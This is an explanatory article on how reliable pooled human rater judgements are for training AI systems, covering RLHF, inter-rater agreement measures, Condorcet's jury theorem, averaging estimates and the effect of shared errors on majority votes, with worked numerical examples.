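# How reliable is knowledge pooled from many human raters when it is used to train AI

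## What raters do in AI training and what their judgements are evidence of

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems train and test them partly on human judgements. They pay large numbers of people to read what a system has written, or to sort the material it will learn from, and to record opinions, such as that a comment is abusive or that one summary is better than another. These people are called raters, and those whose judgements a developer collects form a rater pool. Raters disagree and make mistakes, so developers often put the same question to several of them and compute a single answer, called a pooled judgement, from their replies.

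Leading companies still rely on raters, but outsiders know little about how much. Anthropic's system card (a public report on a model's training and testing) for Claude Opus 4.8, a May 2026 model, lists three jobs for them: "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that compares such clauses across companies. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes human preferences as one source of training signal among several. AI systems now supply some of the preferences, and in mathematics or programming a developer can often use a program to check the answer. This leaves raters mostly with work that no program can check, where their judgements are also hardest to check. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026)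 read OpenAI's public reports from 2017 onward and found the disclosures too thin for people with differing viewpoints to evaluate the finished systems.

### Labels and preference comparisons

A label assigns one item to a category or gives it a score: a rater marks a claim true, false or unverifiable, say, or rates an answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a reading from an imperfect instrument and split the reading into parts:

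label = true value + item error + rater error + momentary error

Rater error is stable. For example, a rater without medical knowledge might always mark as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. Momentary error comes from tiredness or distraction, as when a rater correctly accepts on one occasion that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, but denies it on another. Item error comes from the question itself, so an ambiguous claim can lead two raters to make the same mistake. Averaging over many raters reduces rater error and momentary error, provided the errors fall in different directions. It does not reduce item error, because the formula treats that error as the same for every rater.

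A preference comparison is a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers like the format because people find it far easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. The form may offer five or eight grades of preference, but developers commonly keep only which answer the rater preferred. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct. If both answers are wrong, the choice records only which one the rater found less bad.

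These comparisons are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. Suppose a user asks why summer is warmer than winter. Answer A is one confident sentence: the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. Answer B, which is correct, is a longer paragraph about the tilt of the Earth's axis.

1. Three raters compare the answers. Two choose A, perhaps because it matches something they half remember from school.
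2. The developer combines the votes, and by majority A wins. (If only one rater saw the pair, that single vote goes forward.)
3. The developer adds the result to many others and trains a reward model on them, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer.
4. The developer adjusts the AI system by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with scores, so that it tends to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

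Nobody looks up the astronomy in any of these four steps. One bad comparison among thousands does little harm, but if raters often prefer the familiar explanation to the true one, the system learns to give the familiar one. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, leaves out the reward model and trains the system directly on the comparisons, so it depends on the raters just as much.

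### Accuracy and agreement

The two raters who chose A agreed with each other and were both wrong. Agreement is how often raters match each other, which differs from accuracy, or how often their judgements match the truth. To measure accuracy, a developer needs gold labels, which are answers it treats as correct, usually from experts or its own staff. Agreement is easier to report because it can be calculated from the ratings alone.

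The plain percentage of matches is misleading even as a measure of agreement, because raters who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) work through an example where two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

| | Rater A: statement | Rater A: request | Total |
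|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters match on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, an observed agreement of 0.70. Rater A calls 30% of the utterances statements, and rater B 40%. Had each of them handed out labels at those rates without reading anything, both would have chosen "statement" 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time and "request" 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, a chance agreement of 0.54. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters actually reached:

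kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than guessing would give.

The correction bites hardest when one category is rare. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, ran two candidate filters for controversial material over 7,795 questions and treated the filters as two raters. The filters matched on 87% of the questions, nearly always because both let the question through. At the rates at which they raised flags, chance alone would have produced about 86%, and kappa was 0.09. Human raters can show a similar gap. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers four studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. There the raters matched more than 85% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, stayed below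 0.45. (With only 100 texts per study, a single changed label could move such a figure a long way.)

Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike the original kappa, which is for two raters and treats all mismatches as equal, alpha works for any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a near miss on a scale as less serious than a wide one. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with four raters, twelve items and seven missing ratings. Alpha is 0.74 if the ratings are treated as unordered categories and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced points on a scale. In a smaller example, two raters agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, but alpha is only 0.095 because their 40% disagreement is close to the roughly 44% expected by chance.

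Neither formula measures whether the ratings are correct. If two raters share a popular misconception about each of ten claims, five true and five false, they will call every true claim false and every false claim true. They agree on all ten, and agreement expected by chance is 0.5, so kappa is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1, even though their accuracy is zero. Artstein and Poesio warn more generally that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

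Low agreement between raters limits how accurate they can be on questions with one right answer, because whenever two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. On a true-or-false question, exactly one is wrong. If two raters agree on 70% of such questions, their average accuracy must be between 15% and 85%. It is 85% if both are right whenever they agree, and 15% if both are wrong whenever they agree. As agreement rises to 100%, this range widens until it runs from 0% to 100%, so full agreement is compatible with any accuracy.

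Developers can also raise agreement among raters without making the ratings more accurate. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. They succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of comic home movies, ended up in the same violence category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, where few viewers would have put it.

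### What a judgement is evidence of

Asking whether a rating is accurate assumes that the rater had a judgement to report. In *Position* (ICML 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues doubt that raters always have one. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, they found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They then examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical content at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 of them as expressing no real opinion. They chose those cases for their inconsistency, so the proportion can't be applied to ratings in general. They also grant that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

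Averaging does not always cancel out this kind of inconsistency. In a second dataset, which contained harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the rest, and dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is not yet known whether dropping them also produces a better reward model. But Ghafouri and colleagues are right that a developer needs to know that the replies express judgements before asking how to combine them.

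Coyne argues that developers give raters one of three roles, usually without defending the choice or even noticing that they have made one.

A rater may stand in for the developer, who cannot read every answer, and judge answers as the developer would. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early RLHF system, OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when screening applicants. Any disagreement with the developer then counts as the rater's error, so the developer can overrule the rater without loss but cannot learn from the rater that its own judgement was wrong.

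A rater's reply may instead serve as evidence, so an unexpected reply gives the developer a reason to reconsider. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant in this category. Its researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, did not filter raters by agreement, and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lighter checking.

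A rater may instead have the authority to decide. The rater's answer then counts because of who gives it, as a citizen's vote does, whether or not there is a right answer. In Coyne's view, a single rater lacks this authority. A random or representative group might have it if the developer agrees to follow the group's decisions. The group would then work rather like a small legislature.

Raters' votes can be evidence about the world or about what a community believes, and the accuracy of the pooled judgement depends on which of these the developer wanted to know. The raters mentioned earlier, who thought the Earth was closer to the Sun in summer, gave misleading evidence about the seasons, but their votes may be good evidence of what people believe about the seasons. Replacing them with astronomers would ruin that evidence.

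Coyne draws out what each role means for the design of a rating project:

| What the raters do | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine their votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | People likely to judge as the developer would | The developer's gold labels; agreement | Majority, with dissent as noise |
| Give evidence about the world | People who know the subject | Agreement | Majority is usually enough |
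| Give evidence about a community's beliefs | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the shares, such as 60% to 40% |
| Decide with authority | A random, representative group | Neither gold labels nor agreement | A question of fairness; majority rule is the usual starting point |

The lower two rows rule out agreement checks because disagreement is part of what the developer is trying to measure. If a community divides 60 to 40, over values or anything else, honest raters from it will disagree, and removing the dissenters would hide that division. The reason for allowing agreement checks in the row on evidence about the world is less secure. Coyne accepts them there because agreement suggests that raters are converging on a real standard, but raters who share a misconception also agree. Gold labels would be a better check if they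 come from somebody who knows the answer. If they record only the developer's opinion, the raters are again just extending that opinion.

Instructions can confuse raters' roles as easily as selection can. Raters asked which answer best fits company policy are acting as an extension of the developer, while raters asked whether most people would find an answer offensive are providing evidence about a community. The InstructGPT raters were told to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that a rater given this instruction cannot tell whether to apply company policy, a personal understanding of the words or the community's standards. Raters who settle this differently are answering different questions, and no method of counting their votes can correct for that. Coyne allows one harmless overlap between the roles. If a developer's own preference is simply to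 get the facts right, it should choose raters who know the facts, not raters who resemble it.

The role raters should play depends on the task. Coyne would generally leave an AI system's tone to the developer, consult community standards on what is offensive, and let a representative group decide whether the system should take a stand in a political controversy. The correct dose of a medicine depends on evidence about the world, and Coyne would turn to raters there because developers know no more about it than raters do. Even if that is true, the raters may not know the dose either. Pooling the answers of ten people without training in pharmacology might be no more accurate than asking one of them, and asking a single pharmacist might be more accurate than either. For any task with a factually correct answer, the developer therefore needs to know when a pooled judgement is accurate and when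 one expert would do better.

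## Why many independent judgements can beat one better judge

Suppose a developer can check whether a claim is true by asking either one expert who is right 90% of the time or nine raters who are each right 70% of the time. If the raters make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is also right about 90% of the time. The mathematics comes from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

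### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two premises:

- Independence: whether one rater is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right.
- Better-than-chance accuracy: every rater has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than 1/2.

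If both hold, the majority of an odd number of raters becomes more accurate as the number grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For n raters, the probability that the majority is right is a binomial sum:

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

Each term is the probability that exactly k raters are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. A majority of nine is right if five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are. At 70% accuracy the five terms are

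0.1715 + 0.2668 + 0.2668 + 0.1557 + 0.0404 = 0.9012

The same formula gives the accuracy of majorities of other sizes:

| Accuracy of each rater | 3 raters | 9 raters | 41 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 90% | 98% |
| 45% | 43% | 38% | 26% | 16% |

When raters are only slightly better than guessing, it takes many of them to match the expert. At 60% accuracy it takes 41 raters, and at 55% more than 160. Halving the edge over guessing roughly quadruples the number needed. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) point out in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that the theorem's effect reverses below 50%, where adding raters pushes the majority's accuracy towards zero. For example, the majority vote of 101 raters who are each right 45% of the time is less accurate than a coin flip.

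Adding two raters to an existing group shows why 50% is the turning point. They can change the result only if the group was divided by a single vote. In that case the other votes cancel out, and the majority is right with probability p, like a single rater. The probability that the majority is wrong and both new raters are right, which corrects the result, is (1 − p) × p². The probability that the majority is right and both new raters are wrong, which overturns a correct result, is p × (1 − p)². The new raters are more likely to correct the result than to make it wrong exactly when p is above 1/2.

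The majority is also more likely to be right when the margin is wider. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, each vote of margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by p/(1 − p), which is 7/3 for raters who are right 70% of the time. A 5–4 vote is therefore right only 70% of the time, the same as a single rater, while a 7–2 vote is right about 99% of the time. The 90% figure for nine raters averages over close and lopsided votes, and a developer who records only the winning answer can't tell which kind of vote produced it.

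Raters who never meet can still fail to be independent, for instance if they all learned the same myth at school. For a majority to beat a single rater, raters must also be right more than half the time on the question at hand, not only on average. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on easy questions, which make up 60% of the work, and 45% of the time on the rest. One rater gets 66% of all the questions right, and a majority of nine gets 74%. With 41 raters the figure drops to 70%, and with 101 it is back at 66%, because accuracy on the easy questions can barely rise any further while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, found the same pattern in simulations and mathematical analysis, with moderate-sized groups often the most accurate over the range of difficulty found in real tasks.

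*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) considers raters about whom nothing is known. If each rater's accuracy is drawn independently from a distribution centred on 50%, the probability that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as more raters are added is zero. This assumption is harsh, since it makes raters as likely to be misinformed as informed. But the result means that a developer needs some evidence, such as a test against gold labels, that its raters beat chance on the kind of question they will face.

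The money for extra raters could instead be spent on training one rater. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) compares these uses of a fixed budget of working time. Suppose an untrained person can only guess and is right half the time, and each hour of study adds ten percentage points of accuracy. One rater who studies for three hours reaches 80%. Three raters who study for an hour each reach 60%, and their majority is right 65% of the time. In this model the three can do better than the one only if each learns more than twice as fast as the person working alone, perhaps because they teach one another. So the case for a crowd is strongest when raters already know something about the subject and the developer doesn't have to pay for them to learn it.

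### Averaging numerical estimates

When raters give numbers, such as a harmfulness score out of 100, a developer can average them. The classic example is a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where people paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. From 787 usable guesses, the statistician Francis Galton reported a median (the middle guess) of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb in *Vox Populi* (1907). Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used Galton's papers to correct the median to 1,208 lb and the ox's weight to 1,197 lb, which was also the mean of the guesses.

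Individually, the people who made those guesses were much less accurate. According to Wallis's figures, 434 guessed too high, 352 too low, and one exactly right, and the standard deviation of the guesses was 62 lb. The low guesses missed by more on average, so the high and low errors cancelled out.

A short derivation shows how much an average gains from this kind of cancelling. Call the true value t, one rater's estimate x, and the mean of all the estimates m. The rater's error splits into two parts:

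x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average this over all the raters. The middle term vanishes, because the distances above the mean and below it add up to zero. What remains can be rearranged as

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean, which statisticians call the variance. For the ox, the average squared error and the spread were both about 3,831, leaving an error of zero.

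Averaging rarely cancels errors completely. An adult human has 206 bones. If three raters guess 180, 200 and 250, their average squared error is 883 and their spread, the average squared distance from their own mean, is 867. The difference, 16, is the squared error of their average, so the average, 210, is off by 4. If all three instead half remember the figure for newborn babies, which is close to 300, and guess 280, 300 and 350, the spread is still 867, but the average squared error is 11,683 and the average, 310, is off by 104.

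The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of estimates, whether or not the raters are independent. It guarantees that the squared error of the average is no larger than the raters' average squared error, but not that the average is close to the truth. For that, the errors have to fall evenly around the true value, which *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes as the first explanation that comes to mind for the success of crowds. A developer can't improve an average by recruiting people who guess wildly, because wild guesses raise the average squared error along with the spread.

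The ox contest is a single success, so it is weak evidence of how often crowds do this well. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that much of the evidence for wise crowds consists of anecdotes like this one. It also notes that a median is automatically closer to the truth than about half of the individual guesses, since if the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below. Comparing the crowd with the contest's winner is a harder test. The Plymouth mean tied with the single winning card, which nobody could have picked in advance.

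The contest also attracted people with relevant experience. Galton mentioned butchers and farmers, some of them highly expert, though he thought other contestants relied on hearsay and their own fancies. Perry-Coste (1907), who knew similar contests in Cornwall, suspected in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* that the great majority of entrants there worked with cattle. If that was also true in Plymouth, the contest shows the effect of pooling estimates from people who judge animals for a living, and it is weak evidence about raters who know little of their subject.

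The mean was more accurate than the median in Plymouth, but it is easier to distort. One joke entry of a million pounds would have more than doubled the mean and hardly moved the median. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, add that a rater who thinks the others' estimates are too low can raise the mean by exaggerating, but gains nothing by doing so if the median is used.

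### When weaker raters join

Condorcet assumed that all raters are equally accurate. When they are not, a larger group can do worse than a smaller one. Start with the expert who is right 90% of the time and add two raters who are right 60% of the time. The majority is right if the expert is right and at least one rater agrees, or if the expert is wrong and both raters are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792

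Accuracy falls from 90% to 79%, because the two weaker raters can now outvote the expert. Adding more raters like them eventually brings accuracy back to 90%, but it takes 32 of them. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the general pattern: adding much weaker members can lower a majority's accuracy at first, but the majority of a large enough independent group approaches 100% accuracy as long as the members' average accuracy stays above 50%.

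Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, give a test for whether adding two people improves the majority judgement of a group whose members are all right more often than chance. They do if their odds of being right, multiplied together, exceed the odds of the best existing member. For example, an expert who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and a rater who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. Two such raters have a product of 3 × 3 = 9, which only equals the expert's odds, so two equally good raters must each be right more than 75% of the time to improve on the expert. They overrule the expert only when they agree with each other, so adding them helps if two agreeing raters are more likely to be right than the expert.

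By the same test, adding two raters with accuracies of 60% and 65% improves the majority vote of any odd-sized group of raters who are each 70% accurate, even though it lowers the group's average accuracy. If the group has three raters, the majority vote's accuracy rises from 78.4% to 79.6%. In larger groups, new raters can fail the test and still help, as the later additions to the expert's group did.

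Adding one member who is more accurate than the group's average can make its majority vote less accurate. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, give the example of two people who are always right and one who guesses and is right half the time. Their majority is always right. A fourth member who is right 90% of the time is better than their average of 83%, but will sometimes make the same mistake as the guesser and force a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, the group's accuracy falls to 97.5%.

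Feld and Grofman also prove that if every member is right at least half the time, the majority is at least as accurate as the average member. Pooling such raters is therefore no worse than picking one at random, though it may be worse than picking the best. The guarantee can fail if some members do worse than chance. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, one member is always right and two are right 28% of the time. Their average accuracy is 52%, but their majority is right only 48% of the time.

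A group can also contain more than one strong member. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, consider two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Romaniega Sancho calculates that a simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, so either of the two experts would do better alone. Giving the experts more weight raises this to 92.7%, because the other three then decide only when the experts disagree. To do this, the developer has to know who the experts are.

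### Majorities that contradict themselves

Another problem arises when raters answer several connected questions. Suppose an AI system advises a patient to take a medicine. The advice is sound only if the medicine treats the illness, the stated dose is correct, and the medicine is safe with the patient's other drugs. Five raters judge each of these three conditions and then the advice as a whole.

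| | Treats the illness | Dose is correct | Safe with other drugs | Advice is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rater 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share saying yes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Each rater's answers are consistent, yet the majority accepts all three premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the doctrinal paradox, named after courts where several judges vote both on the conditions for liability and on liability itself. A developer who used the majority answer to each of the four questions would train an AI system on contradictory labels. A developer who asked only about the three points would conclude that the advice was sound, even though the majority would call it unsound if asked about it as a whole.

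Pooled numerical estimates can be inconsistent in the same way. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, whose product is €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. Using means also produces a mismatch.

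No cleverer way of counting avoids the problem entirely. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions constrain one another, no pooling method can do all of the following:

- accept any set of individually consistent judgements;
- always return a consistent result;
- treat all raters alike;
- stay neutral between rival sets of answers;
- settle each question only from the answers to that question;
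- leave a result unchanged when one more rater comes to agree with it.

They consider the last two the most open to dispute. One way to avoid the problem is to pool the judgements on the premises and work out the conclusion from the results, instead of settling each question separately.

Condorcet's formula shows how much this can help. Suppose the three points about the medicine are all true, and 101 raters judge each point independently with 75% accuracy. Majorities will almost certainly accept all three, and the developer can infer that the advice is sound. But each rater accepts all three only about 42% of the time (0.75³), which is worse than chance, so a direct vote on the advice as a whole is right only about 6% of the time. If one of the points is false, both methods nearly always correctly reject the advice.

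This approach works well when it is clear which questions are the premises, as with the medicine. Dietrich and List warn that in a system of interconnected quantities, such as an economy, it may not be clear which quantities to treat as premises, and the choice affects the answer. In their example, pooling output per worker and the number of workers gives an output per worker of €106,000, while pooling total output and the number of workers, then dividing the first by the second, gives about €112,000.

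## What shared errors do to a majority

Condorcet's theorem implies that if 100,000 people are each right just 51% of the time, their majority will be wrong only about once in eight billion questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) work out this case in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. They take the implausible result as a sign that one of the theorem's premises is false, and they blame the premise that people are right or wrong independently of one another. A developer can forbid its raters to talk to or copy one another, but raters who work separately can still make the same mistakes.

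### Common causes

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The government prevents them from communicating and adopts the majority view. But the advisers all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories, so most wrongly forecast growth. Consulting more advisers wouldn't help much, because the new ones would have read the same figures.

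The figures and the theories are common causes, meaning influences that act on more than one person's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists shared language and concepts, and circumstances such as noise or heat. A common cause can be unrelated to the question. In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann describe jurors who are more lenient on sunny days. Even if the defendant is known to be innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the day is sunny, which would make the next juror more likely to acquit too. Similarly, one rater's misjudging a claim is evidence that something about the claim is misleading, which would make other raters more likely to misjudge it.

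A majority vote is less reliable when raters tend to be wrong on the same items. Agreement doesn't reveal these shared errors, since accurate raters agree too. A developer can detect them only by checking the raters' answers against gold labels, which are answers already known to be correct.

### The effective number of raters

Suppose n raters are each right with probability p. Let r be the average correlation between one rater's being right and another's, so r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If each correct vote scores 1 and each wrong vote scores 0, the average score is the share of raters who are right.

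*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of this share, for votes among an AI system's repeated attempts at a problem. Each score has a variance of p(1 − p). Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of raters adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p), and averaging n scores divides the total by n²:

variance of the vote share = [n × p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) × r × p(1 − p)] / n² = p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

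For m independent raters r is 0, and the variance is just p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent raters whose vote share would be equally steady:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the effective number of raters. The denominator equals nr + (1 − r), which is at least nr, so the effective number can't exceed 1/r however many raters the developer hires.

| Average correlation r | 9 raters | 100 raters | 1,000 raters | Upper limit (1/r) |
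|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

When the correlation between voters' errors is 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten independent ones, as Aksu (2026) notes in *Odds Law*. If each of the thousand is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the share who are right varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 14.6 points, so on some items the share will fall far below 70%.

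The effective number measures how steady the vote share is. The majority's accuracy also depends on whether that share ever falls below half, and two rater pools with the same effective number can differ greatly in how often it does.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose raters judge claims as true or false, and that four claims in five are clear and one in five is misleading. The misleading ones might include the popular belief that the colour red enrages bulls. Each rater is right 80% of the time on clear claims and 20% of the time on misleading ones. Within each kind of claim, the raters err independently. A single rater's accuracy is

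0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A developer who knew only this figure might put it into Condorcet's formula and expect nine raters to reach 87%. In fact the majority of nine is right on 98% of the clear claims and on only 2% of the misleading ones:

0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.020 = 0.788

| Number of raters | Accuracy if errors were independent | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 76% | 74% |
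| 9 | 87% | 79% |
| 41 | 99% | just under 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | just under 80% |

With more raters, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the clear claims and wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy cannot exceed 80% however many raters there are.

Unanimity is also much weaker evidence than it seems. If all nine raters were independent and right 68% of the time, a unanimous verdict would be right 99.9% of the time. Here it is right only 80% of the time, because the nine are as likely to agree on the wrong answer to a misleading claim as on the right answer to a clear one. If a developer trained an AI system only on unanimous labels, one in five of those labels would still be false.

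The correlation in this example comes entirely from the difference between the two kinds of claim. It equals the variance of the raters' accuracy across claims divided by p(1 − p), or 0.0576 / 0.2176 ≈ 0.26, which makes nine raters worth about 2.9. (That figure doesn't belong in Condorcet's formula. Three independent raters with 68% accuracy would reach 76%, while these nine reach 79%.)

### The tension between independence and competence

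Sorting the claims into clear and misleading ones does not make Condorcet's theorem apply to all of them. The raters are independent within each group, but on the misleading claims they are worse than chance, which violates the theorem's other premise. If the developer recombines the groups, the raters are better than chance on average but no longer independent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that this difficulty arises for almost any realistic question. Judgements become independent only once their common causes, such as the evidence, the wording of the question and the weather, are held fixed. The more of these details a description of the situation includes, the more likely it is to describe one in which most people go wrong. Raters may well be right more often than not about medical claims in general, but this is much less plausible for every individual claim, including those that a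 popular website gets wrong.

Their alternative, the competence-sensitive jury theorem, still assumes that raters are independent within each situation but requires less competence. Raters may do worse than chance in some situations, provided that their accuracy is any given distance above 50% at least as often as it is the same distance below. In the example, accuracy is 30 points above 50% on four claims in five and 30 points below on one in five, so the condition holds. The majority's accuracy then never falls as the group grows, but it approaches a limit. That limit is the probability that the situation favours the truth, plus half the probability that it favours neither answer.

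This condition failed in the earlier example, where raters were right on 80% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones. Their accuracy was often 5 points below chance and never 5 points above, so larger majorities eventually did worse. Larger majorities keep improving here because the condition holds.

The theorem changes how a developer should spend money. Under Condorcet's premises, educating raters hardly matters because a large enough crowd is nearly infallible anyway, but under Dietrich and Spiekermann's, education and discussion can matter a great deal because they can turn a misleading situation into a clear one. If a short explanation of how bulls see colour raised raters' accuracy on that claim from 20% to 80%, the majority would probably get it right, which a million extra votes at 20% accuracy would not achieve.

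Another possible way to avoid shared errors is to give each rater separate evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. If each test is right more often than not, and only the patient's condition links the results, the majority of a large enough group of doctors will almost certainly be right. The encyclopedia calls the second assumption implausible. It's even harder to satisfy in a labelling project, where raters normally all look at the same text on the same screen.

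### When correlation only slows the majority down

Some correlation is much less damaging. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half the items and 60% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 75%, and their errors are correlated at 0.12 because they all find the same items difficult. By the formula, any number of them is worth at most about eight independent raters. The majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as raters are added, because the raters beat chance even on the hard items. A majority vote is right 87% of the time with nine raters, 95% with 41 and 99% with 101. Nine independent raters with 75% accuracy would already reach 95%, so the correlation increases the number of raters needed for a given accuracy.

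Aksu proves more generally that, as the number of raters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that shared circumstances have pushed the raters' accuracy below 50%, leaving aside circumstances in which accuracy is exactly 50%. If shared circumstances never push accuracy that low, the probability of a wrong majority still falls towards zero, and correlation only slows the fall.

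The size of r doesn't show which case a developer is in. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on 98% of items and 20% of the time on the remaining 2%. Their errors are correlated at only 0.04, which allows an effective number of up to 24, three times the limit in the 90%-and-60% example. But their majority cannot be right more than 98% of the time. If the misleading 2% concern drug overdoses, the 98% ceiling matters more than the effective number.

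People do fall below chance in realistic labelling tasks. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which university students labelled images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When the students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. The miss rate rose as the researchers took majorities of three, five and seven judgements. When half the cells were cancerous, pooling reduced the miss rate.

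Because individual raters miss close to 50% of cancerous cells, pooling their judgements should do only slight damage. If every cancerous cell were equally hard to spot, a majority of seven would miss 52.4% of them. But a developer who paid for seven judgements per image would expect a large improvement, and would get none on the cancerous cells, which matter most. Overall accuracy could easily hide the problem, since someone who called every cell harmless would be right 90% of the time.

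### Measuring dependence

Estimating r requires a set of items that all the judges have answered, with a gold label for each. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r for AI judges, which are AI models that do a rater's job. Nine models from seven companies each labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine models have since been superseded. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels for every item, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

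The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. Two other sets of items gave 2.3 and 2.5, and a set of preference comparisons gave 2.0. On the first set, the majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli also sorted the items into three levels of difficulty and simulated nine judges who made the same kinds of error at the same rates as the models at each level, but independently of one another. The majority of these simulated judges was right about 94% of the time.

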